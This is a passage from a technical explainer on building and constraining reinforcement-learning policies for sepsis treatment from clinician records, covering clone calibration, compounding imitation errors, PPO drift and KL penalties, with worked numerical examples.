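| Neural network | 0.213 | 0.246 | 0.399 | 0.426 |
| Random forest | 0.214 | 0.254 | 0.309 | 0.337 |
| Logistic regression | 0.249 | 0.269 | 0.309 | 0.356 |

The neural network's distance doubled between the mildest and the most severe cases, from 0.213 to 0.426. The distance for nearest neighbours rose from 0.129 to 0.199. Raghu and colleagues attributed the poor results at high severity to the small number of such patients.

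The comparison may favour nearest neighbours, since the target is also a nearest-neighbour estimate. That estimate relies on the assumption that clinicians treat physiologically similar patients alike. If a network correctly accounts for a difference between a patient and the 150 neighbours, its prediction will differ from the target and count as an error. Very sick patients also have fewer close neighbours, so the target is probably least reliable where the network seems worst. Even a perfect model would not score zero, because the target comes from only 150 decisions. If clinicians divided their choices evenly among eight treatments, the shares in a sample of that size would differ from the true ones by about 0.09 through chance alone.

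Another of their tests did not need this target. They split the sepsis patients into two groups and used the second group's records to estimate the value of the clinicians' policy in the first. The first group's actual results gave the true value. The split was random in one version of the test. In the other, the first group was half of the patients who never received vasopressors, and the second group was everyone else. The figures are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

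| Evaluation method and split | Nearest neighbours | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weights, random split | 2.48 | 4.04 |
| Importance weights, vasopressor split | 2.04 | 4.65 |
| Doubly robust, random split | 2.04 | 2.02 |
| Doubly robust, vasopressor split | 3.90 | 3.90 |

With importance weights alone, the nearest-neighbour probabilities gave much better estimates. With a *doubly robust* method, which adds a model that predicts outcomes, the choice of clinician model made almost no difference because the outcome model largely determined the result. The study therefore supports careful calibration most strongly for evaluations that rely on the weights.

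Matsson and colleagues reported much lower calibration errors in 2025. For sepsis, their decision trees and recurrent network all had an SCE of 0.4 to 0.5 percent. Adding this up over 25 treatments and halving it, as total variation does, gives about 0.05 to 0.06. But they had recalibrated their models beforehand, and SCE compares averages over many patients, so an overestimate for one patient can cancel an underestimate for another in the same bin. The 2018 study instead compared probabilities state by state. Matsson and colleagues also did not separate the scores by severity, so a clone could match their figures and still be badly wrong about the sickest patients.

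The clone with the lowest validation loss does not always give the most accurate evaluation. Hanna and colleagues tried several networks on records from a simulated one-legged robot. The network with the lowest validation loss had two hidden layers, but a network with one hidden layer produced an evaluation error about 25 percent lower.

### Disagreement among clinicians

A clone with perfect probabilities can still misrepresent the people it was trained on, because hospital records pool the decisions of many clinicians. *The Medkit-Learn(ing) Environment* (2021), a simulator of medical decisions, represents this variation as a mixture:

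$$\mu(a \mid s) = \sum_i w_i\, q_i(a \mid s)$$

where $q_i$ is the policy of one clinician or group and $w_i$ is its share of the decisions. In the four-dose example, a probability of 0.30 for the low dose could mean that every doctor gives it to 30 percent of such patients. It could also mean that 30 percent of doctors always give it and the rest never do. The same clone would fit both cases equally well.

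*Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) calls such groups practice phenotypes. For example, some clinicians may gather more evidence before committing to a treatment, or accept more side effects for a stronger one. A larger data set may therefore contain more approaches to treatment as well as more patients.

Blending different doctors' approaches can produce treatment that no one would choose. Suppose half the doctors give a patient a lot of fluid and no vasopressor, and the other half give little fluid and a vasopressor. A model that predicts average doses will output a moderate amount of each. A model that predicts the two drugs independently will assign a quarter of its probability each to a lot of fluid with a vasopressor and little fluid without one. A distribution over complete dose combinations avoids both mistakes within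 a single time window. But unless the model's predictions depend on earlier choices, it may switch between the two approaches from window to window. It would follow the same approach for four windows in a row only one time in eight.

In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied whether hospital patients who needed oxygen should receive a loop diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys remove fluid. They estimated disagreement among clinicians at about 23 percent. Because their model sorts patients into only 60 states, part of that figure may reflect real differences between patients in the same state. Separating those differences from disagreement among clinicians requires comparing individual clinicians' decisions on similar patients.

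### Copied habits, errors and unequal treatment

An accurate clone reproduces both the clinicians' mistakes and their good decisions. Weisenthal still considers some imitation important in medicine, because departing from standard practice can cause its own problems.

A clone will also copy unequal treatment. Suppose clinicians start vasopressors in 30 percent of the patients in one group and 10 percent of equally ill patients in another. A clone that assigns starting vasopressors a probability of 0.30 in the first group and 0.10 in the second is perfectly calibrated in both, and a penalty for departing from it would discourage a policy from correcting the difference. Leaving group membership out of the state may not help, because other variables can reveal it. If none does, and the groups are the same size, the clone will give everyone a probability of 0.20, which matches neither group's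 care.

Researchers therefore have to compare how clinicians treated similar patients in different groups, in addition to measuring how well the clone predicts clinicians' decisions. The comparison is difficult when a group is small. Lee and colleagues studied 36,570 hospitalisations, of which 4,295 were of Black patients but only 27 were of Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients.

Other errors come from decisions that the model cannot represent. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) defines *misspecification error* as the error that remains when none of the policies available to the learner matches the expert's. Neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove it. If a doctor raises the dose because a patient's skin looks mottled, and the record does not mention skin, a clone trained on that record cannot reliably reproduce the decision.

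### How small errors compound

Held-out records test a clone only on states that followed from clinicians' decisions. Once the clone chooses treatments itself, a mistake can take the patient into a state that clinicians seldom encountered, where the clone is more likely to make another one. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of decisions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as

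$$J(\hat\mu) \le J(\mu) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of following a policy for $T$ steps. The bound assumes that each step costs between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the imitator differs from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the states that the *expert* encounters.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) contains a short argument for the square. The probability that the first mistake happens at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, which is at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case the imitator is lost from then on and pays the full cost of the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. Adding up over all the steps gives

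$$\varepsilon\,\bigl(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\bigr) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le T^2\varepsilon$$

Three days of treatment contain 18 four-hour windows. With an error rate of 1 percent, the sum is 1.71 and the looser bound $T^2\varepsilon$ is 3.24. If each mistake affected only the step where it happened, the total would be 0.18.

The argument requires an expert who always makes the same choice in the same state, but clinicians' choices vary, and even two doctors with identical policies would often choose different doses. For policies that give probabilities, $\varepsilon$ can instead be the total variation distance between them in each state, because two policies at distance $\varepsilon$ can be paired so that they choose the same action with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The clone in the four-dose example is 0.10 from the records. With 18 steps, $T^2\varepsilon$ is then 32.4, but the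 total cost can never exceed 18, so the bound guarantees nothing about a clone with errors of this size, although such a clone may still perform well.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* describes problems where the learner's errors unavoidably grow quadratically, even when the expert always makes the same choice in the same state. Errors can grow even faster for a clone that predicts exact infusion rates instead of choosing among 25 combinations. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, for some problems of this kind, the errors of simple cloning methods grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the expert's recorded actions are easy to fit.

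Errors compound less if the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. Ross and colleagues show that the imitator's shortfall relative to the expert then grows only in proportion to $T$, provided the imitator is accurate in the states it reaches itself. Their method, DAgger, trains it on those states by letting it act, asking the expert what they would have done, and adding the answers to the training data. A hospital cannot let a half-trained clone treat patients, though clinicians could comment on simulated cases. Recovery also depends on the treatment, since staff can turn down a vasopressor quickly but need longer to remove excess fluid.

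A clone that relies on the previous dose is especially prone to compounding errors, because each dose it chooses becomes part of the next state. Researchers who have a model of how patients respond to treatment can check for this by letting the clone treat simulated patients and comparing the share on vasopressors in each window with the share in the records. A gap that widens over the stay would suggest compounding errors or a fault in the patient model.

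### A checklist

Researchers can carry out these checks before they begin to improve the policy:

- Measure calibration separately for each range of severity. A single average would have hidden the doubling of the neural network's error in the 2018 study.
- Measure it for each type of treatment. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), the model of an existing coaching system had an ECE of 0.157 for which tool the system used and 0.050 for the style of its reply. A sepsis clone may likewise predict fluids better than vasopressors, or the reverse.
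- Repeat the measurements at every hospital where the clone will serve as a reference. When Pei and colleagues took their language model to a second site, they left it unchanged but fitted the numerical parts of the system again on local data.
- Test the clone on a later period. Lee and colleagues fitted their clinician model to admissions from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 2019. Its estimated mortality of 6.2 percent equalled the true figure, but this is weak evidence. Their effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients to which the estimate is equivalent, was the full 6,805. That happens only when all the weights are equal, and equal weights reproduce the observed mortality however poor the clone is.
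- Compare the predicted and actual numbers of each rare treatment, and list the treatments with too few cases to judge. If the clone predicts 10 and clinicians gave 40, its importance weights for that treatment are about four times too large.
- Ask clinicians to review sample states, including some in which the clone is confident but disagrees with the recorded treatment. They can also judge whether its general tendencies make sense. The model that Lee and colleagues fitted gave diuretics more often to older patients, to those who had received them the day before, and to those with high levels of BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain.

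## Improving the cloned policy in small steps

In the second step of their 2018 procedure, Raghu and colleagues used copied weights and small updates to keep the new policy close to the clinicians' decisions, but they did not limit how far the updates could move it in total.

### The procedure

1. Copy the clone's weights, $\varphi$, into a second network of the same shape, whose weights are $\theta$. At this point both networks give every dose the same probability.
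2. Train a separate model on the records to predict how a patient's condition changes after each treatment.
3. Pick a recorded stay at random and take a starting state from it.
4. Simulate ten windows, or forty hours, of treatment. In each window, draw a dose according to the new policy's probabilities and use the patient model to produce the next state.
5. Adjust $\theta$, with a small learning rate, so that doses followed by higher returns become more probable. Then return to step 3.

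The patient model replaces experiments on patients, but it comes from the same records as the clone, so simulating more patients cannot reveal the effects of treatments missing from those records. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of such simulators, warns that an inaccurate simulator can amplify bias and argues that policies derived from simulators need constraints.

The model predicts how the patient's measurements will change from one window to the next, using the states and treatments from the current window and the previous three. Raghu and colleagues compared four versions on held-out patients. The mean squared error was 0.195 for linear regression, 0.171 for an ordinary neural network, 0.122 for a recurrent network and 0.220 for a Bayesian network, which gives a range of predictions instead of one. They chose the ordinary network, whose error was only 12 percent lower than linear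 regression's, because the recurrent network predicted badly in the early windows of a stay. They did not report the error from predicting no change, which would have been a useful comparison because many measurements barely move in four hours.

In sample simulations, the chosen network followed the general trend of the SOFA score for some patients but not others, and its accuracy fell as the simulation went on. Raghu and colleagues thought the network might still be good enough to help find better policies.

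The paper also does not explain whether the ten-window simulations included the +15 reward for survival and the −15 for death. The small intermediate rewards are easy to compute from a simulated patient's SOFA score and lactate level, but the model predicts measurements, not deaths. If the simulations left out the rewards for survival and death, the policy learned mostly to lower lactate, because a fall of one unit in lactate adds about 1.5 to the reward, as much as a fall of twelve points in SOFA.

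### Two update rules

Raghu and colleagues tried two ways of adjusting the weights. The older one, REINFORCE, follows from a short calculation. In a single state, the average return is $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)R(a)$, and its slope with respect to the weights is

$$\sum_a R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a)$$

The right-hand side is an average over doses drawn from the policy itself, so simulated treatments can estimate it. Each treatment then gives an update

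$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, A_t\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A_t$ is the *advantage*, the return minus the normal return for such a state. The simplest form of REINFORCE uses the return itself. Subtracting the normal return makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. If we fixed $A_t$ at 1 and replaced the simulated doses with the clinicians' doses, this would be the update that trained the clone.

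In the four-dose example, the policy starts with the clone's probabilities, which are 0.60 for no vasopressor, 0.30 for the low dose, 0.08 for the medium dose and 0.02 for the high dose. Suppose a simulated patient receives the low dose and the advantage is 1. If the update is applied directly to the scores behind the probabilities, with a learning rate of 0.1, the low dose's score rises by 0.07. The scores for no vasopressor, the medium dose and the high dose fall by 0.06, 0.008 and 0.002. The probability of the low dose then rises from 0.300 to 0.326, and the probability of no vasopressor falls from 0.600 to 0.573.

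The high dose is chosen in only two of every hundred simulations, so its score changes slowly on average. But one lucky result can raise the score by 0.098, and the return depends on everything that happens after the dose. REINFORCE did relatively poorly for sepsis, and Raghu and colleagues gave results only for the other rule, proximal policy optimization (PPO).

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO to get several updates out of each batch of simulations. After the first update, the policy that generated the batch is already out of date. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between the current and the earlier probability of each action,

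$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

and maximises the average of

$$\min\bigl(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\bigr)$$

where $\epsilon$ is usually 0.2 and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. If the low dose did well, raising its probability improves this objective until it reaches 0.36, and raising it further brings nothing. If the dose did badly, the incentive to lower its probability ends at 0.24. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way, for instance by making a bad dose more than 20 percent likelier. The unclipped term then applies, and the next update can correct the mistake.

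Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other limit, the average was −0.39, because training left the policy far worse than random on one task.

### What a small learning rate limits

For a small change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is approximately

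$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \ln\pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta \ln\pi_\theta^{\top}\bigr]$$

The matrix $F$ is the *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly the action probabilities respond to each weight and each pair of weights. The formula has no term proportional to $\Delta\theta$ because the divergence is zero at $\Delta\theta = 0$ and never negative, so its slope there is zero. For the REINFORCE update above, the formula gives 0.00169 nats, and a direct calculation gives 0.00174. Halving the learning rate would cut the divergence to about a quarter.

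A small learning rate limits each update, but the total distance from the cloned policy also depends on how many updates there are and whether they point in the same direction. Suppose one update produces a divergence of 0.0001 nats. If 100 such updates all point in the same direction, the change in the weights is 100 times as long and the divergence is $100^2$ times as large, or about 1 nat. If their directions are unrelated, the updates partly cancel, their squared lengths add up, and the total divergence is only about 0.01 nats.

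The difference is large in clinical terms. Moving the low dose from 0.30 to 0.37 and shrinking the others in proportion costs about 0.01 nats. Giving every such patient the low dose costs 1.2. (The approximation is rough at distances like these, but the contrast holds.)

In real training, each update contains both noise and a consistent push towards higher predicted returns. Suppose the consistent part makes up only a tenth of each update's length, and so a hundredth of its KL divergence. After 100 updates, the consistent part and the noise have each contributed about 0.01 nats. After 1,000 updates, the noise has contributed 0.1 nats and the consistent part 1.0. A long run of tiny steps therefore takes the policy wherever the patient model predicts higher returns, even where those predictions are wrong. Halving the learning rate and training for twice as long produces much the same policy.

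Schulman and colleagues note that PPO usually works better with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's updates according to the size of its recent gradients. With Adam, a learning rate of 0.0001 can therefore move the weights a very different distance than it would in plain gradient ascent.

### Drift under PPO

Clipping limits change relative to $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy from the previous round. After each round, PPO replaces $\pi_{\text{old}}$ with the latest policy and the allowed range moves with it, so clipping doesn't limit the total distance from the clone.

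Suppose the patient model wrongly favours the high dose, and the probability of choosing that dose rises by the full 20 percent in every round. It starts at 2 percent and reaches 5 percent after five rounds, 12 after ten, 31 after fifteen and 77 after twenty. The first round moves the policy 0.0004 nats from the clone. After the twentieth, the policy is about 2.5 nats from the clone and gives most patients a dose that clinicians rarely chose, even though every round stayed within the 20 percent limit.

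Even within a round, clipping limits the policy's change only loosely, because it removes the incentive to go further but does not prevent it. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) describes clipping as a heuristic constraint on change between successive policies. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that clipping produces exactly the same gradient as a KL penalty between successive policies, with a strength that varies from sample to sample.

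In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this drift in language models trained with PPO. Without a penalty for leaving the initial policy, the KL divergence from it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. This would happen if updates kept pushing the policy in the same direction, whereas the divergence would grow linearly if the updates were unrelated.

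In a second case, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026, *Explore More, Drift Less*) trained a language model to operate everyday applications, using a very small learning rate (0.000003) and only one update per batch, so the ratio $\rho_t$ was always 1 and clipping had no effect. They compared a run with a light penalty for leaving the starting model to a run without one. The two learned almost identically at first. After about 70 updates, the run without a penalty lost nearly all the randomness in its choices, and its score on development tasks levelled off at 81.6, while the run with the penalty reached 87.3. They made only one run of each kind, so chance may account for some of the gap, but the small learning rate alone did not prevent this loss of randomness.

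### Does learning from simulated treatments keep the policy close?

Reinforcement learning arguably stays near its starting point anyway, because it learns only from actions the current policy already takes. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to supervised training for fine-tuning language models and a robot-control model on new tasks. When both methods did equally well on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had moved less and kept more of their earlier abilities.

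They also proved that when rewards are either 0 or 1, policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE converge, under certain conditions, to the policy closest to the starting point among all those that always succeed. In the four-dose example, suppose the low and medium doses always succeed in simulation and the other two always fail. The closest successful policy keeps the clone's proportions, 0.30 to 0.08, so it gives the low dose to 79 percent of patients and the medium dose to 21 percent. Its divergence from the clone is 0.97 nats. Always giving the medium dose would succeed equally often, but its divergence would be 2.53 nats.

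This protection is weaker than it appears. The closest successful policy can still be far from the clinicians' policy, as 0.97 nats is. Sepsis returns are also graded, not 0 or 1, so one dose usually has the highest predicted return, and only the policy that always gives that dose achieves the maximum. If the patient model wrongly predicts the highest return for the high dose, that policy is 3.91 nats from the clinicians' policy. Sampling from the policy slows the approach to such a dose, but a long run still ends there.

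Later work also gives reason to doubt how much of the effect comes from the sampling. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small language models to imitate larger ones for 150 updates. They varied the learning rate and, separately, whether the small or the large model wrote the training text. At the lower learning rate, average performance on unrelated tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11 to 14 points, and who wrote the text made little difference. Since the number of updates was fixed, the learning rate largely set how far the weights could move, which fits the arithmetic above. These models learned by imitation rather than from rewards, so the result does not directly contradict the one for reinforcement learning.

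The shape of the starting policy may also matter. In a simplified model, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning preserves earlier behaviour better than supervised training when the starting distribution has several peaks, but that supervised training can do better when it has one. States in which nearly all clinicians make the same choice are closer to the single-peak case.

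### Stopping at a set distance

Checking the distance directly takes little compute, since both networks can compute all 25 probabilities for any state. Researchers can save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, every few updates and log its KL divergence from the clone on held-out patients. The average divergence can be small even when the policy has changed a lot in a few states. If the policy is unchanged in 99 states out of 100 and 1 nat away in the last, the average is 0.01 nats. The log should therefore break the distance down by severity of illness. It should also cover states from the simulations, because the new policy may lead patients into conditions that are rare in the records.

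With this log, researchers can set a budget and stop when the policy reaches it, instead of guessing how many updates to run. At 0.0001 nats per update, a budget of 0.05 nats would last for 22 updates in the same direction or about 500 in unrelated directions.

Choosing the budget is harder. Gao and colleagues trained policies against a learned reward model and used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the learned score kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve

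$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

fitted the true score well, with constants $a$ and $b$ that depended on the reward model. It peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. An explicit KL penalty gave no better true score at a given distance than stopping early did, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. A learned patient model resembles their learned reward model, but sepsis researchers have no stand-in for the truth and cannot see where the peak lies. They have to fix the budget in advance or rely on off-policy estimates, which become less reliable as the policy moves away.

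Another remedy is to add a penalty on the distance between the two sets of weights:

$$\lambda \sum_j (\theta_j - \varphi_j)^2$$

A penalty on weight changes pulls the policy's weights back towards the clone's, whereas the penalty used in fitting the clone pulls them towards zero. It is simple, but it treats all weights alike, even though some affect the probabilities far more than others. In a small image-recognition experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues tested how well different measures of change predicted how much a network would forget. KL divergence from the starting network explained 96 percent of the variation. Three measures of weight change explained 34 to 58 percent, and even the one weighted by Fisher information explained only 58. Researchers who penalise weight changes should therefore still log the KL divergence.

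Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020), in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, used a more direct method, keeping a behaviour-cloning term in the objective while they improved their policy.

### What the 2018 experiment found

Raghu and colleagues did not report the distance between their improved policy and the clinicians, and readers can't work it out because the paper gives neither the learning rate nor the number of updates. Other sepsis studies do report such measures. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* reports how often its policies agree with clinicians, the probability they give to the clinicians' choices, and the KL divergence. In *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Ding and colleagues found that a policy trained by deep Q-learning matched physicians' choices in 15 percent of states. A policy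 that combined this one with the treatments of similar patients who survived matched them in 30 percent.

The 2018 paper reports the estimated value of five policies. Raghu and colleagues tried using the clinicians' policy for the mildest and most severe cases, where the patient model was less accurate, and the PPO policy for the rest. They attributed the inaccuracy to a weak signal in mild cases and unpredictable changes in severe ones. The last column of the table comes from an estimator that uses a model of returns without importance weights.

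| Low SOFA | Medium SOFA | High SOFA | Importance weights | Doubly robust | Return model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | PPO | PPO | 10.8 | 11.5 | 9.33 |
| PPO | PPO | Clinicians | 11.7 | 11.8 | 9.35 |
| Clinicians | PPO | Clinicians | 12.1 | 12.8 | 9.35 |
| PPO | Clinicians | PPO | 7.63 | 7.58 | 9.34 |
| Clinicians | Clinicians | Clinicians | 10.2 | 9.87 | 9.36 |

By the first two estimators, using PPO only for medium-severity cases does best, and using it for all cases improves on the clinicians by less. Using it only for mild and severe cases is clearly worse than leaving every case to clinicians. Raghu and colleagues suggest that clinicians follow effective protocols in mild and severe cases, and that their decisions vary more in between, which leaves room for improvement. The pattern also fits a simpler explanation, that the policy is worst where its patient model is worst.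 Either way, if the estimates are right, the small learning rate did not keep the policy close enough to clinicians' practice to be harmless in mild and severe cases.

The paper reports no confidence intervals or effective sample sizes, so a gap of two points may be noise. Peng and colleagues computed intervals for a similar cohort and called the variances large. The average return in the records was 9.90, but the first estimator puts the clinicians' return at 10.2. If the evaluated policy was the neural-network clone, its disagreement with the nearest-neighbour model used for the weights could explain the difference.

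The size of the gain is also suspicious. A survival scores 30 points more than a death before discounting. If the intermediate rewards stayed the same, the gain of 1.9 on the first estimator would mean about 6 fewer deaths per 100 patients, and the gain of 2.9 on the second would mean almost 10 fewer, when only 13 per 100 died.

The first two estimators share the same importance weights, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The third gives all the policies nearly the same value, with a spread of 0.03 points and the clinicians' policy very slightly ahead of every blend. Its estimate for the clinicians' policy is also 0.54 below the recorded average, a much larger difference than that spread. Choosing the blend with the highest estimated value also favours overestimates, just as choosing the dose with the best observed survival does. The blend is a reasonable candidate for further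 testing, but the experiment does not establish that it would save lives.

### Stopping after one improvement

Researchers can improve the cloned policy in a single round instead of monitoring its distance from the clone over many rounds. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) first estimate $Q$ for the policy that produced the records. For sepsis, $Q$ would be the value of a dose when clinicians choose all later doses, so the estimate would not depend on a new policy's untested choices. The researchers then improve the cloned policy once against this fixed estimate, with a limit on its distance from the clone. This improvement can contain thousands of weight updates, but they do not re-estimate $Q$ for the new policy and then improve the policy again.

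Using simulated robots, they compared this with several full rounds and with constant alternation between estimating and improving. Higher scores are better. The "medium" records come from a moderately skilled policy.

| Robot and records | One round | Several rounds | Constant alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker2d, medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
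| HalfCheetah, random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |

Further rounds made the policy worse on the medium records because each new policy favoured actions whose estimated value had been too high, and the next estimate came from the same data and repeated the errors. The 2018 sepsis procedure could have the same problem, since the patient model's mistakes remain through every update. More rounds helped with random records, which cover a wide range of actions. Hospital records are probably more like the medium ones, because clinicians are fairly good and seldom try unusual doses. Brandfonbrener and colleagues could tune their settings by running policies in the simulator, but a hospital has no equivalent.

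More recent results favour several rounds in some circumstances. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) divided one improvement into as many as four smaller ones, each kept close to the policy before it. On nine simulated movement tasks, one stage and four stages scored about the same when the total step was small (66.6 and 69.1). When it was moderately large, the one-stage score fell to 41.9 and the four-stage score rose to 79.9. The final four-stage policies were farther from the recorded actions than the one-stage policies, so the better score did not come from staying closer to those actions. Choi and colleagues also ran four stages with every later stage kept close to the first stage's policy. Results varied by task, but the average score was 0.7 points higher than when each stage was kept close to the previous one.

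## Adding a penalty for departing from clinicians

A small learning rate only slows a policy's drift from the clone, and early stopping cuts the drift off at a chosen point. A penalty puts a price on distance, so training settles where a further departure would cost more than it seems to gain. In a single patient state, the aim is to choose the probabilities $\pi(a)$ that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\mu)$$

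The first term is the policy's average estimated value. The weight $\beta$ is the amount subtracted from that value for each nat of divergence.

### Solving for the best policy

This problem has an exact solution. The probabilities must sum to 1, which adds a constant $\nu$ to the calculation. Setting the slope with respect to each $\pi(a)$ to zero gives

$$Q(a) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\hat\mu(a)} + 1\right) - \nu = 0$$

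Solving for $\pi(a)$, and collecting everything that is the same for all doses into one number $Z$, gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\hat\mu(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{a'} \hat\mu(a')\,e^{Q(a')/\beta}$$

The best policy therefore starts from the clone's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the dose's estimated value. A dose with zero probability under the clone keeps zero probability.

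In the four-dose example, suppose the estimated values are 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.95, on a scale where 1 means certain survival. The high dose's value of 0.95 is inflated because only two patients received that dose.

| Dose | Cloned probability | Estimated value | Best policy, $\beta = 0.5$ | Best policy, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Low | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
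| Medium | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| High | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.47 |

With $\beta = 0.5$ the policy ends 0.02 nats from the clone, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it ends 1.3 nats away. The distance jumps because of how $\beta$ affects the odds of the high dose against no vasopressor. These odds are 1 to 30 under the clone, and the difference in value, 0.45, multiplies them by $e^{0.45/\beta}$, which is about 2.5 when $\beta = 0.5$ and 90 when $\beta = 0.1$.

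If the true value of the high dose is 0.40, the lighter penalty lowers the true average value from 0.544 under the clone to 0.505, even though the average estimated value rises from 0.555 to 0.765. With $\beta = 0.5$ the true average rises slightly, to 0.549, because the gain from the small shift towards the low and medium doses outweighs the loss from the small shift towards the high one.

The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards. If survival scored +15 and death −15, as in the 2018 two-step procedure, the differences in value would be 30 times as large, and $\beta$ would have to be 30 times as large to have the same effect. Errors in the clone also affect the learned policy. The faulty clone described earlier gave the high dose a probability of 0.005 and moved the rest of that dose's probability to the medium dose. At $\beta = 0.1$, using it would cut the high dose's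 probability in the learned policy from 47 percent to 18 percent.

A big enough error in the learner's values still outweighs the penalty. If the learner valued the high dose at 5 instead of 0.95, the policy would give it to 99 percent of patients even with $\beta = 0.5$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) analyses this weakness for language models.

### Penalising departures over a whole stay

When a stay spans many windows, researchers can subtract $\beta \ln(\pi(a \mid s)/\hat\mu(a \mid s))$ from the reward each time the policy chooses a dose. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, giving the high dose lowers the reward by 0.32. Giving no vasopressor raises it by 0.13, because the policy now does so less often than clinicians. The amount subtracted, averaged over the policy's own choices, equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

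*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) points out that a single update of the clone's log-probabilities with a learning rate of $1/\beta$ would also produce the one-state solution. A heavy penalty thus resembles a small step, except that repeating the optimisation does not move the policy any further.

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared two places to put the penalty. Including it in the value estimates lowers the value of a dose that leads to later departures from the clone. A penalty applied only in the policy update doesn't account for those later departures. They trained policies for four simulated robots on records from mediocre controllers. Including the penalty in the value estimates usually scored slightly better but was slightly more sensitive to its settings. Replacing KL divergence with other measures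 of distance made no consistent difference.

Neither version solves the problem of repeated doses. Both penalise the policy for starting an unusual dose but hardly at all for continuing it, because the clone gives continuing a high probability once the policy has started the dose.

### Reversing the direction of the divergence

Researchers can also penalise the divergence in the opposite order, $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\mu \,\|\, \pi)$. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that this order penalises a policy for giving low probability to actions that the reference often takes, whereas the original order penalises it for taking actions that the reference rarely takes. The reversed order is convenient offline because it averages over the reference's actions, which are already in the records.

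The same method of solution now gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\beta\,\hat\mu(a)}{\nu - Q(a)}$$

where $\nu$ is the number above the highest estimated value that makes the probabilities sum to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the high dose gets 75 percent, compared with 47 under the original order, although each policy is about 1.3 nats from the clone by its own measure. The reversed penalty averages over the clinicians' choices, and the high dose makes up only 2 percent of those, so raising its probability costs little except what it takes away from the other doses.

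The two penalties differ more for a dose that clinicians never gave. Suppose the clone gives the high dose a probability of zero and the other three options keep their proportions. The original penalty rules the dose out, but under the reversed penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ its probability is still 74 percent. The reversed penalty is better at preserving common treatments, though. When $\beta$ falls to 0.05, the probability of giving no vasopressor is 7 percent under the reversed penalty and 0.4 percent under the original. The original order is the safer choice for keeping a policy away from treatments with little evidence.

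### Combining imitation and value in prescriptions

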